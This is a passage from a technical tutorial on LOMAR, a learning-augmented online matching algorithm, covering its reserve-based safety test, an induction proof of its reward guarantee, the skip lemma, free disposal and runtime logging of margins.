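Passing the test is sufficient to keep the promise, whatever arrives next, but it isn't always necessary. If arrival 1 had been the last one, choosing a would have left the combined algorithm with 3 against Greedy's 4, which is more than half. If another arrival had then paid 2 at a and nothing elsewhere, the totals would have been 3 and 6, which is exactly half. Only a reward above 2 at a would have broken the promise. Since a reward of 5 could not be ruled out, rejecting the proposal was correct with B = 0.

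In other cases, the test is stricter than uncertainty about the future requires. Suppose an item has a capacity of 100 and the total number of arrivals is known in advance to be 60. The item can't fill up, so the combined algorithm can always copy the expert's assignments to it, but the formula still adds w_max(u) to the reserve for each extra unit.

A program can correct this if the number of remaining arrivals is known. If m arrivals are left after the current one, the expert can send at most m of them to item u, and the combined algorithm has room for c(u) − k(u) more. The number of the expert's future assignments to u that it can't copy is then at most the smaller of k(u) − k^π(u) and k(u) + m − c(u), or zero if either is negative. At the last arrival, m is 0, so the reserve disappears. LOMAR's formula doesn't use m, so it also works when the instance's length is unknown.

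The formula also assumes that every blocked arrival yields the maximum reward and that spare capacity earns nothing. Both assumptions are safe but often pessimistic. The formula also doesn't account for how the expert chooses. If the expert never assigns anything to some item, extra units of that item need no reserve. LOMAR's published experiments don't include a version with a looser test, so they don't show how much this caution lowers average reward.

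LOMAR's algorithm also restricts the learned policy by using the expert's action whenever the policy's first choice fails the test, without trying its second choice. The guarantee doesn't require this, because it holds for any action that passes the test. A program could try actions in order of the policy's scores, take the first that passes, and use the expert's action only if none does. Li and colleagues do something similar in their work on memory costs, where actions are points in a continuous space. Their algorithm takes the permitted action closest to the learned policy's proposal, so a slightly too risky proposal needs only a small correction.

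## Proving the bound by induction

LOMAR's guarantee covers instances of any length and any rewards up to the stated maximums, so testing alone cannot establish it. Induction can. Write G_v for the reserve after arrival v, calculated from the units that the combined algorithm and the expert have used by then. The invariant is

R_v ≥ ρ(R^π_v + G_v) − B.

The proof shows that this inequality holds before the first arrival and after every later one.

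### Why the promised bound is not enough

The induction can't use the promised bound, R_v ≥ ρR^π_v − B, as its invariant, although that would be simpler. In the earlier example with items a, b and c, with ρ = 0.5 and B = 0, the bound holds when the combined algorithm's total is 3 and Greedy's is 4, but it fails after the next arrival whatever the algorithm does.

LOMAR never reaches this position, because its test rejects a at the first arrival. The promised bound therefore holds after every step LOMAR takes, but induction on that bound alone can't prove it. In the induction step, we can assume only that the bound has held so far, and totals of 3 and 4 satisfy it, so the proof would have to cover a position from which the bound can fail. The invariant with the reserve excludes that position, since 3 is less than 0.5 × (4 + 5).

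Engineers who verify hardware and software often face this difficulty. A property can be true in every state a system reaches, yet assuming it in one state may not be enough to prove it in the next. The usual remedy is to add facts until the combination does carry over from each state to the next. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), a paper on induction proofs for hardware, calls this inductive strengthening. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) uses the term "counterexample to induction" for a state that shows a property is not inductive. The position with totals of 3 and 4 is such a counterexample, and the reserve is the strengthening that removes it.

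The same thing happens when the guarantee is an upper bound on risk. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies pumps that fill rooftop water tanks. A learned controller schedules the pumping to reduce emissions and energy bills. After every hour, its accumulated safety risk, which grows as the water level moves away from a safe level, must be at most 1 + λ times that of a trusted controller.

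As with the switching costs described earlier, checking only the limit itself can leave the program with no permitted action. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the program is exactly at the limit and its real tank is at a different level from the trusted controller's simulated tank. The controller may then add so little risk in the next hour that every action available to the program exceeds the limit.

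### The proof

Before the first arrival, both totals are zero. Neither the combined algorithm nor the expert has used any capacity, so the reserve is also zero. The invariant is then 0 ≥ −B, which is true because B ≥ 0.

Now suppose the invariant holds after arrival v − 1. At arrival v, LOMAR takes the learned policy's proposal, takes the expert's action, or skips because the expert's item is full.

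**The proposal passes the test.** The test for a proposal x is

R_{v−1} + w(x,v) ≥ ρ(R^π_v + G) − B,

where G is the reserve that would result from accepting x. Once LOMAR accepts it, the left side is R_v and G is G_v, so the test's inequality is the invariant. This case doesn't use the assumption about arrival v − 1 or any property of the rewards. It does rely on the program advancing the virtual run before the test.

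**The proposal fails and the expert's action is available.** Let w be the reward for the expert's choice at arrival v. If the expert skips, w is zero and no counts change. Otherwise, LOMAR and the expert assign the arrival to the same item u. Both totals rise by w, since identical actions earn identical rewards. Both sets of records show one more unit of u in use, so k(u) − k^π(u) stays the same and G_v = G_{v−1}. Adding w to both sides of the old invariant gives

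R_v ≥ ρ(R^π_{v−1} + G_{v−1}) − B + w
= ρ(R^π_v + G_v) − B + (1 − ρ)w.

The last term is at least zero because ρ ≤ 1 and rewards are non-negative, so dropping it from the right side gives the invariant. Each copied assignment adds this term to LOMAR's budget.

**If the proposal fails and the expert's item is full,** LOMAR skips. The proof then uses the *skip lemma*, which states that if the invariant holds before such an arrival, it also holds after the skip. This is because the reserve already includes enough for the unit the expert has just used. The lemma needs each item to have the same capacity in the real and virtual records, and it needs w_max(u) to be a true maximum. No other part of the proof needs either condition.

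LOMAR has no other actions, so the invariant holds after every arrival. The reserve adds up maximum rewards, which are non-negative, multiplied by counts that the formula never lets fall below zero. Since ρ is also non-negative, dropping ρG_v from the right side can only lower it. After the last arrival, this gives

R ≥ ρR^π − B.

The same step works after any earlier arrival, so the promise holds throughout the instance as well as at the end.

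The bound holds however the learned policy chooses its proposals, even if the network is untrained or an adversary wrote it. Retraining the network therefore doesn't require a new proof. The proof also doesn't depend on how the expert makes its decisions, as long as the virtual run records them correctly.

The induction can start at any point where the invariant holds. Suppose a company runs Greedy all morning and switches on the learned policy at noon. The real and virtual records are identical at that point, so the reserve is zero and the invariant holds for every ρ up to 1. A program can also raise ρ partway through an instance, provided the inequality holds at that moment with the new value.

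The program records every quantity in the invariant, so it can check the invariant after each arrival. If a check fails, the code has a bug or one of the assumptions is false.

### A run with all three cases

This run extends the earlier one that began with an arrival worth 3 at c. Items a, b, c and d each have capacity 1 and a maximum reward of 5. The expert is Greedy, ρ is 0.5 and B is 0. Rewards that the table doesn't list are zero.

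| Arrival | Rewards | Greedy's choice | Proposal | LOMAR's action | R | R^π | Reserve | ρ(R^π + reserve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 at c | c | c | c | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 at a, 4 at b | b | a | a | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 at a, 1 at d | a | d | skip | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 at d | d | skip | d | 10 | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The first two proposals pass. At arrival 3, accepting d would bring LOMAR's total to 7, but it would also use a unit of d that Greedy still has, which would make the right side 0.5 × (12 + 5) = 8.5. The proposal fails because 7 is less than 8.5. Greedy's choice, a, is already full in the real records, so LOMAR skips. Greedy's total rises by 5 and the reserve falls by 5, leaving the right side at 6.

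At arrival 4, another skip would leave LOMAR with 6 when it needs 8, so it takes Greedy's choice instead. The left side rises by 4 and the right side by only 2.

If the reserve after arrival 2 had been any smaller than 5, the test could have accepted a proposal with slightly less reward, and the reward would then have fallen below the guaranteed bound at arrival 3.

### A recipe for other problems

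The same argument works for other problems in which the program can simulate the expert. The designer needs a reserve that depends on the real and virtual states, and a fallback action for when a proposal fails. There are three things to do:

1. Write down the most that the expert could still gain on the combined algorithm if the algorithm went back to following it. This is the candidate reserve, and it should be zero when the two states are the same.
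2. Show that the fallback never breaks the inequality. If the fallback earns r, the expert earns r^π, and the reserve changes by ΔG, it is enough that r ≥ ρ(r^π + ΔG).
3. Show that the reserve is never negative.

The condition in the second step must hold for every input and every pair of states the program can reach. It concerns one step at a time, so once the reserve is written down, nobody has to reason about future sequences. Adding the condition to the old invariant gives the new one.

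In matching, copying the expert earns the same reward w in both sets of records and leaves the reserve unchanged, so the condition is w ≥ ρw. A forced skip earns nothing while the expert earns w, so for any positive ρ the reserve must fall by at least w.

A reserve has to be large enough, and it also has to fall when the expert collects a reward that the combined algorithm can't. The obvious test fails because it amounts to using a reserve that is always zero and so never falls. A constant reserve of 1,000 would fail the second step for the same reason.

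The third step detects a different mistake, a matching formula that lets spare units of one item cancel extra units of another. With such a formula, copying the expert would still leave the reserve unchanged, and a forced skip would still lower it by w_max(u), so the second step would succeed. But if the combined algorithm finished with one spare unit that the expert had used, and that unit's maximum reward was 5, the reserve would be −5. The invariant would then prove only R ≥ ρ(R^π − 5) − B, which is weaker than the promised bound.

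Yang and colleagues apply the same method to the water tanks, with the inequality reversed because lower risk is better. Their test requires the program's risk plus a reserve to be at most 1 + λ times the trusted controller's risk. The reserve is a multiplier q_h times the squared difference between the real and simulated water levels after the action in hour h. It is never negative and is zero when the levels match.

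For the second step, they need to show that copying the trusted controller is always safe. Copying it from a different water level can exceed that hour's allowance by at most K times the squared difference in levels, where

K = (1 + 1/λ)β/2

and β limits how sharply the risk function curves. The difference in levels also carries over to the next hour, growing by a factor of at most σ. The old reserve can pay for both effects if

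q_{h−1} ≥ K + σ²q_h.

The formula for the multiplier satisfies this inequality. So if the previous action passed the test, the trusted controller's next action is always permitted, and the program never needs an equivalent of LOMAR's forced skip.

The first step is easier when past decisions have a limited effect on the future. *AdaSwitch* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this property bounded influence. A problem has bounded influence if a different history would change the best result still attainable by at most a fixed amount. For example, a hotel booking occupies a room for a limited time, and a poor choice of what to keep in a computer's cache takes a limited number of page loads to correct.

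Bounded influence suggests that a small reserve may exist, but it doesn't supply one, because it limits changes in the best achievable result. The reserve must limit the gain of a particular expert, which may respond badly to the state it inherits. Chen and colleagues use the property differently, for an algorithm that alternates between a plan based on predicted requests and an online algorithm restarted from the real history. Their algorithm guarantees expected performance relative to OPT, but gives no lower bound relative to an expert's virtual run.

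### When the number of arrivals is known

LOMAR's reserve does not depend on how many arrivals remain, and the previous section corrected this for each item separately. The same proof also allows a limit across all items, which is derived here and is not part of the published algorithm.

Suppose m arrivals remain after the current one, and a list contains w_max(u) once for each extra unit of item u. The reserve becomes the sum of the m largest entries, or of all the entries if there are fewer than m. The rest of the test stays the same.

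For example, let ρ be 0.8, and suppose one arrival remains. The combined algorithm has filled three items of capacity 1 that the expert hasn't used. Their maximum rewards are 5, 5 and 2. LOMAR's reserve is 12, so the test holds back 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. But the last arrival can go to only one item, so the expert can gain at most 5 more than the combined algorithm, and holding back 0.8 × 5 = 4 is enough. The correction for separate items doesn't help, because the last arrival could go to any of the three.

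The induction needs the following checks:

- At the start, the list is empty, so the invariant is again 0 ≥ −B.
- If a proposal passes, the new test's inequality is the new invariant.
- If LOMAR copies the expert, the list stays the same while the number of remaining arrivals falls from m + 1 to m. The m largest entries can't add up to more than the m + 1 largest, so the reserve doesn't rise. The earlier argument for this case then applies.
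- If LOMAR has to skip because the expert's item u is full, one copy of w_max(u) leaves the list. The m largest remaining entries and the removed copy were all in the old list. Their sum is therefore no more than the old reserve, which added up the m + 1 largest entries. The reserve falls by at least w_max(u), which covers the expert's new reward.
- At the end, m is zero and so is the reserve. The invariant is then exactly the promised bound.

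A designer can combine this limit with the correction for separate items. For each item, the list then includes as many copies of w_max(u) as the correction allows, which is the smaller of k(u) − k^π(u) and k(u) + m − c(u), or zero if either is negative. When LOMAR copies the expert, k(u) rises by one and m falls by one, so the number of copies for that item stays the same. After a forced skip, it falls by one. For all other items, it stays the same or falls. The checks above therefore still hold.

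The guarantee also holds when only an upper limit on the number of arrivals is known. If a crowdsourcing site sets that limit at 60 tasks and only 50 arrive, the reserve is still non-negative at the end, so the guarantee holds. The guarantee does not cover a 61st task, because the program may not have reserved anything for it.

The reserve for the water tanks already shrinks with time because the multiplier q_h includes a sum with one term for each remaining hour. A difference of one cubic metre in a tank stays the same if both controllers then pump the same amount, so σ is 1. With the smallest constants that Yang and colleagues allow, the multiplier is therefore proportional to the number of hours left. Over a 24-hour day, it falls to 1/24 of its initial value by the last hour.

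A smaller reserve allows more proposals from the same position, but it may not improve the average result. Yang and colleagues warn that if the reserve is too small in the early hours, the program may move far from the trusted controller's state and have few permitted actions later. To bound the average cost, they set one of the constants in q_h to 1 + 1/√(1 + λ), although safety requires only 1. In matching, a learned policy could similarly use up its permitted loss on early proposals of little value, so a designer should compare average rewards under both tests before adopting the looser one.

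## When a skip or a late return to the expert is safe

The skip lemma covers the one case the induction left open, where a proposal fails the test and the expert's item is already full in the real records. LOMAR then earns nothing while the expert's total rises, but Li and colleagues prove in their appendix that the invariant still holds.

### The skip lemma

Suppose the invariant holds after arrival v − 1:

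R_{v−1} ≥ ρ(R^π_{v−1} + G_{v−1}) − B.

Suppose the expert assigns arrival v to item u and earns w, but LOMAR can't copy this because it has already used all c(u) units of u. Before the arrival, LOMAR had used k(u) = c(u) units, and the expert had used k^π(u) ≤ c(u) − 1, since it still had a unit to assign. The difference k(u) − k^π(u) was therefore at least 1, so the reserve held at least w_max(u) for this item.

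If LOMAR skips, its own total stays the same and the expert's rises by w. The expert has also used one more unit of u while LOMAR has used no more of anything, so the reserve falls by w_max(u). Adding the two changes gives

R^π_v + G_v = R^π_{v−1} + G_{v−1} − (w_max(u) − w).

Since w is at most w_max(u), this sum can't rise. Because ρ ≥ 0, the right side of the invariant can't rise either. The left side hasn't changed, so the invariant holds after the skip.

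A forced skip can even give the learned policy more freedom, because the right side falls by ρ(w_max(u) − w). If the item could have brought 5 and the expert earned only 2 from it, then at ρ = 0.5 LOMAR has to keep 1.5 less reward in reserve.

The example with items a, b and c shows the lemma at work. Let ρ be 0.5 and B be 2. With this slack, the test accepted a at arrival 1, so LOMAR has 3, Greedy has 4 from b, and the reserve is 5. Arrival 2 is worth 5 at a, 1 at c and nothing at b. Greedy puts it in a, which brings its total to 9, and the learned policy proposes c. Accepting would bring LOMAR's total to 4, but it would also use a unit of c that Greedy still has, so the reserve would be 5. The test is

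4 ≥ 0.5 × (9 + 5) − 2 = 5,

which fails. Item a is full, so LOMAR skips. It now has no extra units of any item, the reserve is zero, and the invariant is 3 ≥ 0.5 × 9 − 2 = 2.5, which holds.

Skipping arrival 2 gives up a reward of 1 but keeps c free. Suppose that arrival 3 is worth 5 at c and nothing elsewhere. Greedy's total rises to 14 and the floor to 5. If LOMAR had used c for arrival 2, its total would stay at 4, below the floor. After the skip, it can copy Greedy and reach 8.

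### What the skip needs

The lemma relies on three facts: LOMAR may leave an arrival unassigned, w_max(u) is a true maximum, and each item has the same capacity in both sets of records. A small example, again with ρ = 0.5, B = 2, and a maximum reward of 5, shows what goes wrong without each one.

Some systems can't skip an arrival, such as a load balancer that has to send every job to a server. This requirement does no harm by itself if every item accepts every arrival, even for zero reward. When LOMAR and the expert both assign every arrival, they have used the same total number of units. So if LOMAR has used more units of one item than the expert has, it must have used fewer of another. LOMAR can assign the new arrival to that other item without adding to the reserve. In the example, it could assign arrival 2 to b, which Greedy has already used.

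The guarantee fails when some pairings are impossible. Suppose b can't take arrival 2. LOMAR then has to use c, which brings its total to 4. If arrival 3 is worth 5 at c and 0 at b, Greedy takes c and reaches 14, while LOMAR has to use b and stays at 4, below the floor of 5. The problem is milder when the system allows skips but charges a penalty p for each. A larger reserve of w_max(u) + p/ρ for each extra unit solves it by covering both the penalty and the expert's reward.

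Suppose that skipping is allowed and arrival 2 is worth 9 at a, but the designer set the maximum to 5. Greedy's total is 13 and the floor is 4.5. LOMAR has 3 if it skips and 4 if it takes c, so it falls below the floor either way. When w exceeds w_max(u), a forced skip raises the right side of the invariant by ρ(w − w_max(u)), which is 2 here. LOMAR had 0.5 to spare before the arrival, so the skip leaves it 1.5 short. Over a whole instance, the shortfall is at most the sum of these amounts over all forced skips. Unexpectedly high rewards cause no shortfall when LOMAR can copy the expert, because it earns them too.

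A designer who can't rule out such surprises could instead weaken the guarantee by capping each of the expert's rewards at w_max(u) in the virtual run. The proof then works again, but the lower bound is a fraction of the capped total.

The third fact can fail even if the learned policy makes no bad proposals. Suppose item a is a team of three workers, so its capacity in the virtual records is 3, but two of them have gone home ill. Three arrivals are each worth 5 at a and nothing elsewhere. LOMAR copies Greedy on the first and has to skip the other two. Greedy's virtual total is 15, which sets the floor at 5.5, but LOMAR's total is only 5. The reserve was zero throughout because LOMAR never used more of a than Greedy did.

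One fix is to count the missing workers as units that LOMAR has used. Each then adds w_max(a) to the reserve, so at the start of an instance the slack has to cover ρ · w_max(a) per missing worker, or 5 for the two. Later in the day, LOMAR's accumulated budget can cover part of this. The opposite mistake, setting the virtual capacity below the real one, doesn't break the proof, but it can lower the expert's total and therefore the floor.

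### What a return to the expert needs

LOMAR can return to copying the expert at any time, however far it has diverged. Each copied assignment changes its budget by (1 − ρ)w, and this change is guaranteed not to reduce the budget only if rewards are never negative and ρ is at most 1. The skip lemma holds without either condition.

Rewards can be negative when some assignments lose money. Suppose the expert accepts a loss of 6 on the first arrival to keep a customer happy. Copying that assignment would bring LOMAR's total to −6, below the floor of 0.5 × (−6) − 2 = −5. Skipping would be safe because LOMAR's total would stay at 0 while the expert's fell, and using less capacity than the expert never adds to the reserve. A program should therefore skip whenever the expert's assignment has a negative reward, even if the item has room.

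Changing the fallback does not help when ρ is above 1. Suppose that ρ is 1.2, the slack B is 2, and three arrivals are each worth 5 at a different item. Greedy and OPT both take all three and earn 15, which is the most any algorithm can earn, but the floor is 1.2 × 15 − 2 = 16. Each copied reward of 5 uses up 1 of the slack, so a long enough instance of this kind would exhaust any fixed B.

### What the virtual run needs

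The remaining two assumptions concern R^π, the other total in the comparison. If they fail, the inequality still holds for the recorded totals, but the recorded R^π may not be the total that readers think the guarantee refers to.

The first assumption is that arrivals don't depend on past actions. Suppose a crowdsourcing site has one item with a capacity of 4, and a new client's first task is worth 4. The learned policy proposes a skip, and the test accepts it because 0 ≥ 0.5 × 4 − 2. The client leaves and no more tasks arrive. On the recorded arrivals, the expert would have earned 4, so the floor is 0 and LOMAR's reward of 0 meets it. But if the expert had been in charge, the client would have come back with three more tasks worth 5 each. The expert would have earned 19, and LOMAR's reward would have been below the resulting floor of 7.5.

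*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) identifies the same flaw in the standard definition of regret. Regret compares the learner's losses with those of another action on the loss functions the learner faced. If an adversary reacts to the learner's choices, the other action would have led to different loss functions. In the paper's example, the adversary reacts only to the learner's first action. If that action is y, the loss is 1 in every later round whatever the learner does. Otherwise, the loss is 0 in every later round. A learner that starts with y and plays 1,000 rounds has zero regret, because no action would have done better in any of the rounds it faced. Yet its total loss is 999, and it would have been 0 with a different first action.

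Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner with what would have happened if it had played the other action from the start. Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can make policy regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds against every such adversary, although this is possible when the adversary's memory covers only a fixed number of recent rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same measure for opponents that adapt to a learner's recent policies. LOMAR's virtual run makes the same kind of comparison as ordinary regret, and is correct only if the arrivals would have been the same whichever actions were taken. Some problems can be simulated exactly even when actions change the state, as in the control method of *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*.

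The second assumption matters when the expert is randomized. Suppose there are three items with capacity 1. Three arrivals worth 1 come first, followed by three worth 5, with one arrival in each group for each item. The expert starts by tossing a coin to decide whether to take the early arrivals or wait. In the virtual run, the coin comes up "take", and the expert earns 3. LOMAR copies it and also earns 3, well above the floor for that run. But suppose an engineer compares LOMAR with a second, separately run copy of the expert, whose coin comes up "wait". That copy earns 15, which puts the floor at 5.5 (half of 15, minus the slack of 2), so LOMAR would appear to violate its guarantee.

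What LOMAR guarantees is the bound against its own virtual run, for every result of the coin toss. Averaging over the results gives a bound on expected rewards,

E[R] ≥ ρE[R^π] − B,

as long as the coin doesn't affect the arrivals. An expert that earns λ times OPT in expectation therefore gives LOMAR a floor against OPT in expectation, but not on each run.

A randomized expert can also cause a bug. When a proposal fails, the program has to take the expert's choice already stored in the virtual records. If it calls the expert again, the expert may draw new random numbers and return a different item. LOMAR would then use a unit that the expert hasn't used in the virtual run, without having tested whether its reward condition still holds with the larger reserve.

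The guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for AdaSwitch concerns expected reward. One version of AdaSwitch follows a randomized online algorithm until it has earned enough to cover the risk of relying on predictions. If this test used the reward actually earned, the switching time would depend on the online algorithm's random draws, and that algorithm's guarantee, which assumes an endpoint fixed in advance, would not apply directly. The test therefore uses the average reward over separate simulations with fresh random draws. LOMAR can use the realized total of its virtual run because its proof treats each sequence of random draws separately.

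### Other safe fallbacks

Skipping and copying are two examples of safe fallbacks. In general, a fallback is safe if it preserves the invariant for every possible next input, starting from any pair of real and virtual states that satisfies the invariant. The condition has to cover every such pair because the learned policy may have led to any of them, so it's not enough for the expert to perform well from the states it would have reached by itself.

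When actions are amounts rather than yes-or-no choices, the fallback can be a partial skip. Yang et al. (2024), in *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, study problems such as running AI models from a battery that solar panels recharge. Their fallback uses as much energy as the expert does or, if there isn't enough, all that remains. Suppose the expert's simulated battery holds 10 kWh and the real one holds 4. If the expert uses 6, the program uses 4 and falls 2 short. The gap between the batteries also shrinks by 2, from 6 to 4. Their reserve is this gap multiplied by a rate at least as high as the most reward that one kWh can earn, so it falls by at least the reward the program missed, as in the skip lemma.

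Recharging can't widen the gap between the two batteries, because both receive the same sunlight, and if one reaches its maximum charge and wastes some energy, it is the fuller one. Yang et al. use the partial skip only to prove that at least one permitted action always exists. In operation, their algorithm takes the permitted action closest to the one the learned policy proposes.

Another approach is to take an extra action when returning to the expert. *Simultaneous Competitive and Regret Guarantees for TCP Acknowledgment* (2026) considers a computer that has to confirm the data packets it receives. One acknowledgment can cover several packets, so waiting saves acknowledgments but adds delay. A learner that starts copying an expert's acknowledgment times may have older packets waiting than the expert does, and would then incur a larger delay penalty. An extra acknowledgment at the start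 of the switch can prevent this. The learner's waiting packets are then a subset of the expert's for as long as it copies the expert. The return adds at most one acknowledgment, however long the learner had not been following the expert.

AdaSwitch also allows for a fixed loss from returning. Its online algorithm must be able to restart after any history and still earn a set fraction of the best reward attainable from there, minus a constant. Chen and colleagues make the program wait to follow predictions until the rewards on offer have been large enough to absorb that constant. In matching without free disposal, no small constant limits the loss from returning. An item with a capacity of 1,000 could be full in the real records and empty in the virtual ones, and LOMAR would then miss up to 1,000 of the expert's assignments, so its reserve has to count the extra units one by one.

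### Safe sets in control engineering

Engineers use a similar arrangement to let untrusted controllers run vehicles and other machines. The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems with deep-learning components. The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still keep the system safe. If a car is one metre from a wall at high speed, switching to a controller that brakes is too late to prevent a crash.

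Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that meeting a constraint now doesn't guarantee meeting it later, because a violation may already be unavoidable. The totals of 3 and 4 in the matching example posed the same difficulty when there was no slack. The standard remedy is to keep the system within an invariant set, where every state has at least one permitted action that keeps it there.

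A predictive safety filter does this without computing the whole set. Before it allows a learned action, it searches for a backup plan, a sequence of further actions that ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. If a plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, because the filter can follow the rest of the same plan and then use the simple controller. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) attributes the filter's ability to keep meeting its constraints to this property, called recursive feasibility. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter follows the old plan if it can't find a new one. LOMAR's backup plan is always to copy the expert where possible and skip otherwise, and the reserve ensures that this plan works without a forecast of arrivals.

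These methods keep the system in a safe set, but they don't guarantee a total reward. A delivery robot that stops permanently in the first minute is safe but delivers nothing. Simplex permits this, and its safe controller doesn't have to provide the same functionality as the advanced one (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). LOMAR does need an expert that gets a high reward, because its reward floor is a fraction of the expert's reward.

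LOMAR's invariant also defines a safe set if the state includes the records and totals of both the program and the expert's virtual run. The program's actions can't influence the virtual run. Unlike the car's safe set, where the wall is fixed, this one therefore depends on how well the expert is doing.

The designs also differ in what happens after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control forever once it has taken over. The paper adds a way to return control to the neural controller and to retrain it after it proposes an unsafe action. LOMAR repeats its test at every arrival, so the learned policy can be used again at the next arrival after a rejection.

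### What to log

A program that runs LOMAR should record both totals, the reserve and the margin after every arrival. The margin is the amount by which the invariant holds:

M_v = R_v − ρ(R^π_v + G_v) + B.

It also helps to log the margin that each proposal would have produced, which Li and colleagues compute for training as well. For the example with ρ = 0.5 and B = 2, where the margin starts at 2, the log would look like this if the policy proposed a skip at arrival 3:

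| Arrival | Proposal | Margin if accepted | Action | R | R^π | Reserve | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.5 | a | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | c | −1 | skip | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | skip | −2 | c | 8 | 14 | 0 | 3 |

Negative numbers in the third column are normal and mean only that the test rejected a proposal. A negative number in the last column means there is a bug or a false assumption. The type of action helps identify which one, because the proof gives the exact change each action should produce.

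| Action | Margin afterwards | What to check if it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proposal | The value computed in the test | Whether the test used outdated virtual records, or the program carried out a different action |
| Copy of the expert | Higher by (1 − ρ)w | Whether the reward was negative, ρ is above 1, or the two actions differed |
| Forced skip | Higher by ρ(w_max(u) − w) | Whether the reward exceeded w_max(u), or the capacities differ |

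For a forced skip, the change in the reserve distinguishes the last two causes. If the reward was too high, the reserve still falls by w_max(u), but if the capacities differ, as with the workers who went home, it may not fall at all. Checking the changes as well as the sign of the margin can reveal an error early, when the budget is still large enough that the sign alone would not show it. The log can therefore be used to check the proof's assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly treats monitoring as the runtime counterpart of a system's assurance obligations.

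LOMAR's total can still be above the floor when the margin is negative. The distance between them is M_v + ρG_v, so with a margin of −1, a reserve of 5 and ρ = 0.5, LOMAR is 1.5 above the floor. It may later fall below if the expert collects the reward that the reserve was meant to cover. Once someone has fixed the cause of the negative margin, copying and forced skips can't lower the margin any further. The program can also restore the invariant by raising B by the size of the deficit, which weakens the guarantee to one it can meet.

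Rounding errors can produce false alarms when the margin is exactly zero, as it was after the client's first task. Storing rewards in whole cents and ρ as a fraction avoids these errors.

An operator can't tell from the log whether arrivals depend on past actions. In the client example, the log would show a margin of 0 and no irregular changes, although LOMAR was 7.5 below the floor that the expert's real performance would have set. To detect this, the operator could let the expert handle some randomly chosen days alone and compare its average reward on those days with its average virtual reward on the others. If the expert earns clearly more on the days it handles, the virtual run is underestimating its reward.

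## Deriving the reserve for other problems

A new problem requires a fallback and a reserve large enough to cover it. In matching without free disposal, LOMAR and the expert can end up with different amounts of capacity, so the reserve depends on the number of extra units. In other problems, they may differ in the rewards they hold, their position, or their remaining money. Each kind of difference needs its own reserve formula and a proof that the fallback is safe.

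### Free disposal

With free disposal, only an item's c highest rewards count, so no item is ever full and LOMAR can always copy the expert. But the same assignment can add less to LOMAR's total reward than to the expert's, because it can displace a higher reward for LOMAR than for the expert.

Suppose an item has c = 2. LOMAR's counted rewards for it are 4 and 4, and the expert's are 1 and 6, so LOMAR leads by 8 to 7. Both then assign an arrival worth 10 to this item. LOMAR loses a 4 and has 14, while the expert loses its 1 and has 16. The same assignment has moved the expert from 1 behind to 2 ahead, a gain of 3.

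Li and colleagues find the reserve by comparing the two lists of counted rewards. For each item, sort both lists in increasing order and fill any empty places with zeros. Write e_1, …, e_c for LOMAR's list and e^π_1, …, e^π_c for the expert's. New high rewards push out the lowest ones first, so after i very high arrivals, both have lost their i lowest rewards. By then the expert has gained

(e_1 − e^π_1) + … + (e_i − e^π_i)

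on LOMAR. The instance could stop after any number of arrivals, so the item's reserve is the largest of these c sums, or zero if they are all negative. The total reserve G adds up the items' reserves, and the test has the same form as before: LOMAR's total after the proposal must be at least ρ(R^π + G) − B.

In the example, the differences are 3 and −2, so the sums are 3 and 1, and the reserve is 3. The second sum is LOMAR's current lead, which disappears if two arrivals worth 10 leave both sides with 20.

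Sorting the lists in the wrong direction is an easy mistake in code. Starting from the highest rewards, the differences would be −2 and 3, the sums −2 and 1, and the reserve 1. With ρ = 0.9 and B = 0, a proposal leading to this position would pass the test, because 8 ≥ 0.9 × (7 + 1) = 7.2. If the next arrival is worth 4, it adds nothing to LOMAR's total but replaces the expert's 1. The expert's total rises to 10 and the floor to 9, while LOMAR still has 8. With the correct reserve of 3, the proposal fails the test, because 8 is less than 0.9 × (7 + 3) = 9. At ρ = 0.8, the correct test holds with equality, and LOMAR is exactly at the floor after the arrival worth 4.

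The test is especially simple when c = 1. The reserve for an item is then LOMAR's lead over the expert on that item, or zero if it has none, so the expert's reward plus the reserve equals the higher of the two rewards. LOMAR's total must therefore be at least ρ times the sum of these higher rewards over all items, minus B. If LOMAR has 5 at item a and nothing at b, and the expert has the reverse, both totals are 5, but LOMAR's must be at least 10ρ − B because another arrival worth 5 at a would bring the expert's total to 10 and add nothing to LOMAR's. Li and colleagues used c = 1 in their free-disposal experiments, where LOMAR's average reward fell between Greedy's and the learned policy's.

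This formula does not include the maximum reward w_max(u) because, when a very high reward arrives, LOMAR can copy the expert and collect it too. LOMAR and the expert can then differ only in the rewards they lose. The designer therefore does not need to estimate the maximum, and the guarantee holds even if rewards are unbounded. Since Greedy earns at least half of OPT with free disposal, hedging against it with B = 0 guarantees ρ/2 of OPT.

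### Why copying is safe with free disposal

Suppose the expert assigns an arrival worth w to some item, and LOMAR copies the assignment. Let a be LOMAR's lowest counted reward at that item and b the expert's. Li and colleagues prove (Lemma C.2 in their appendix) that the change in the reserve is at most LOMAR's gain minus the expert's gain. There are four cases.

- If w is below both a and b, neither list changes. Both gains are zero and the reserve stays the same.
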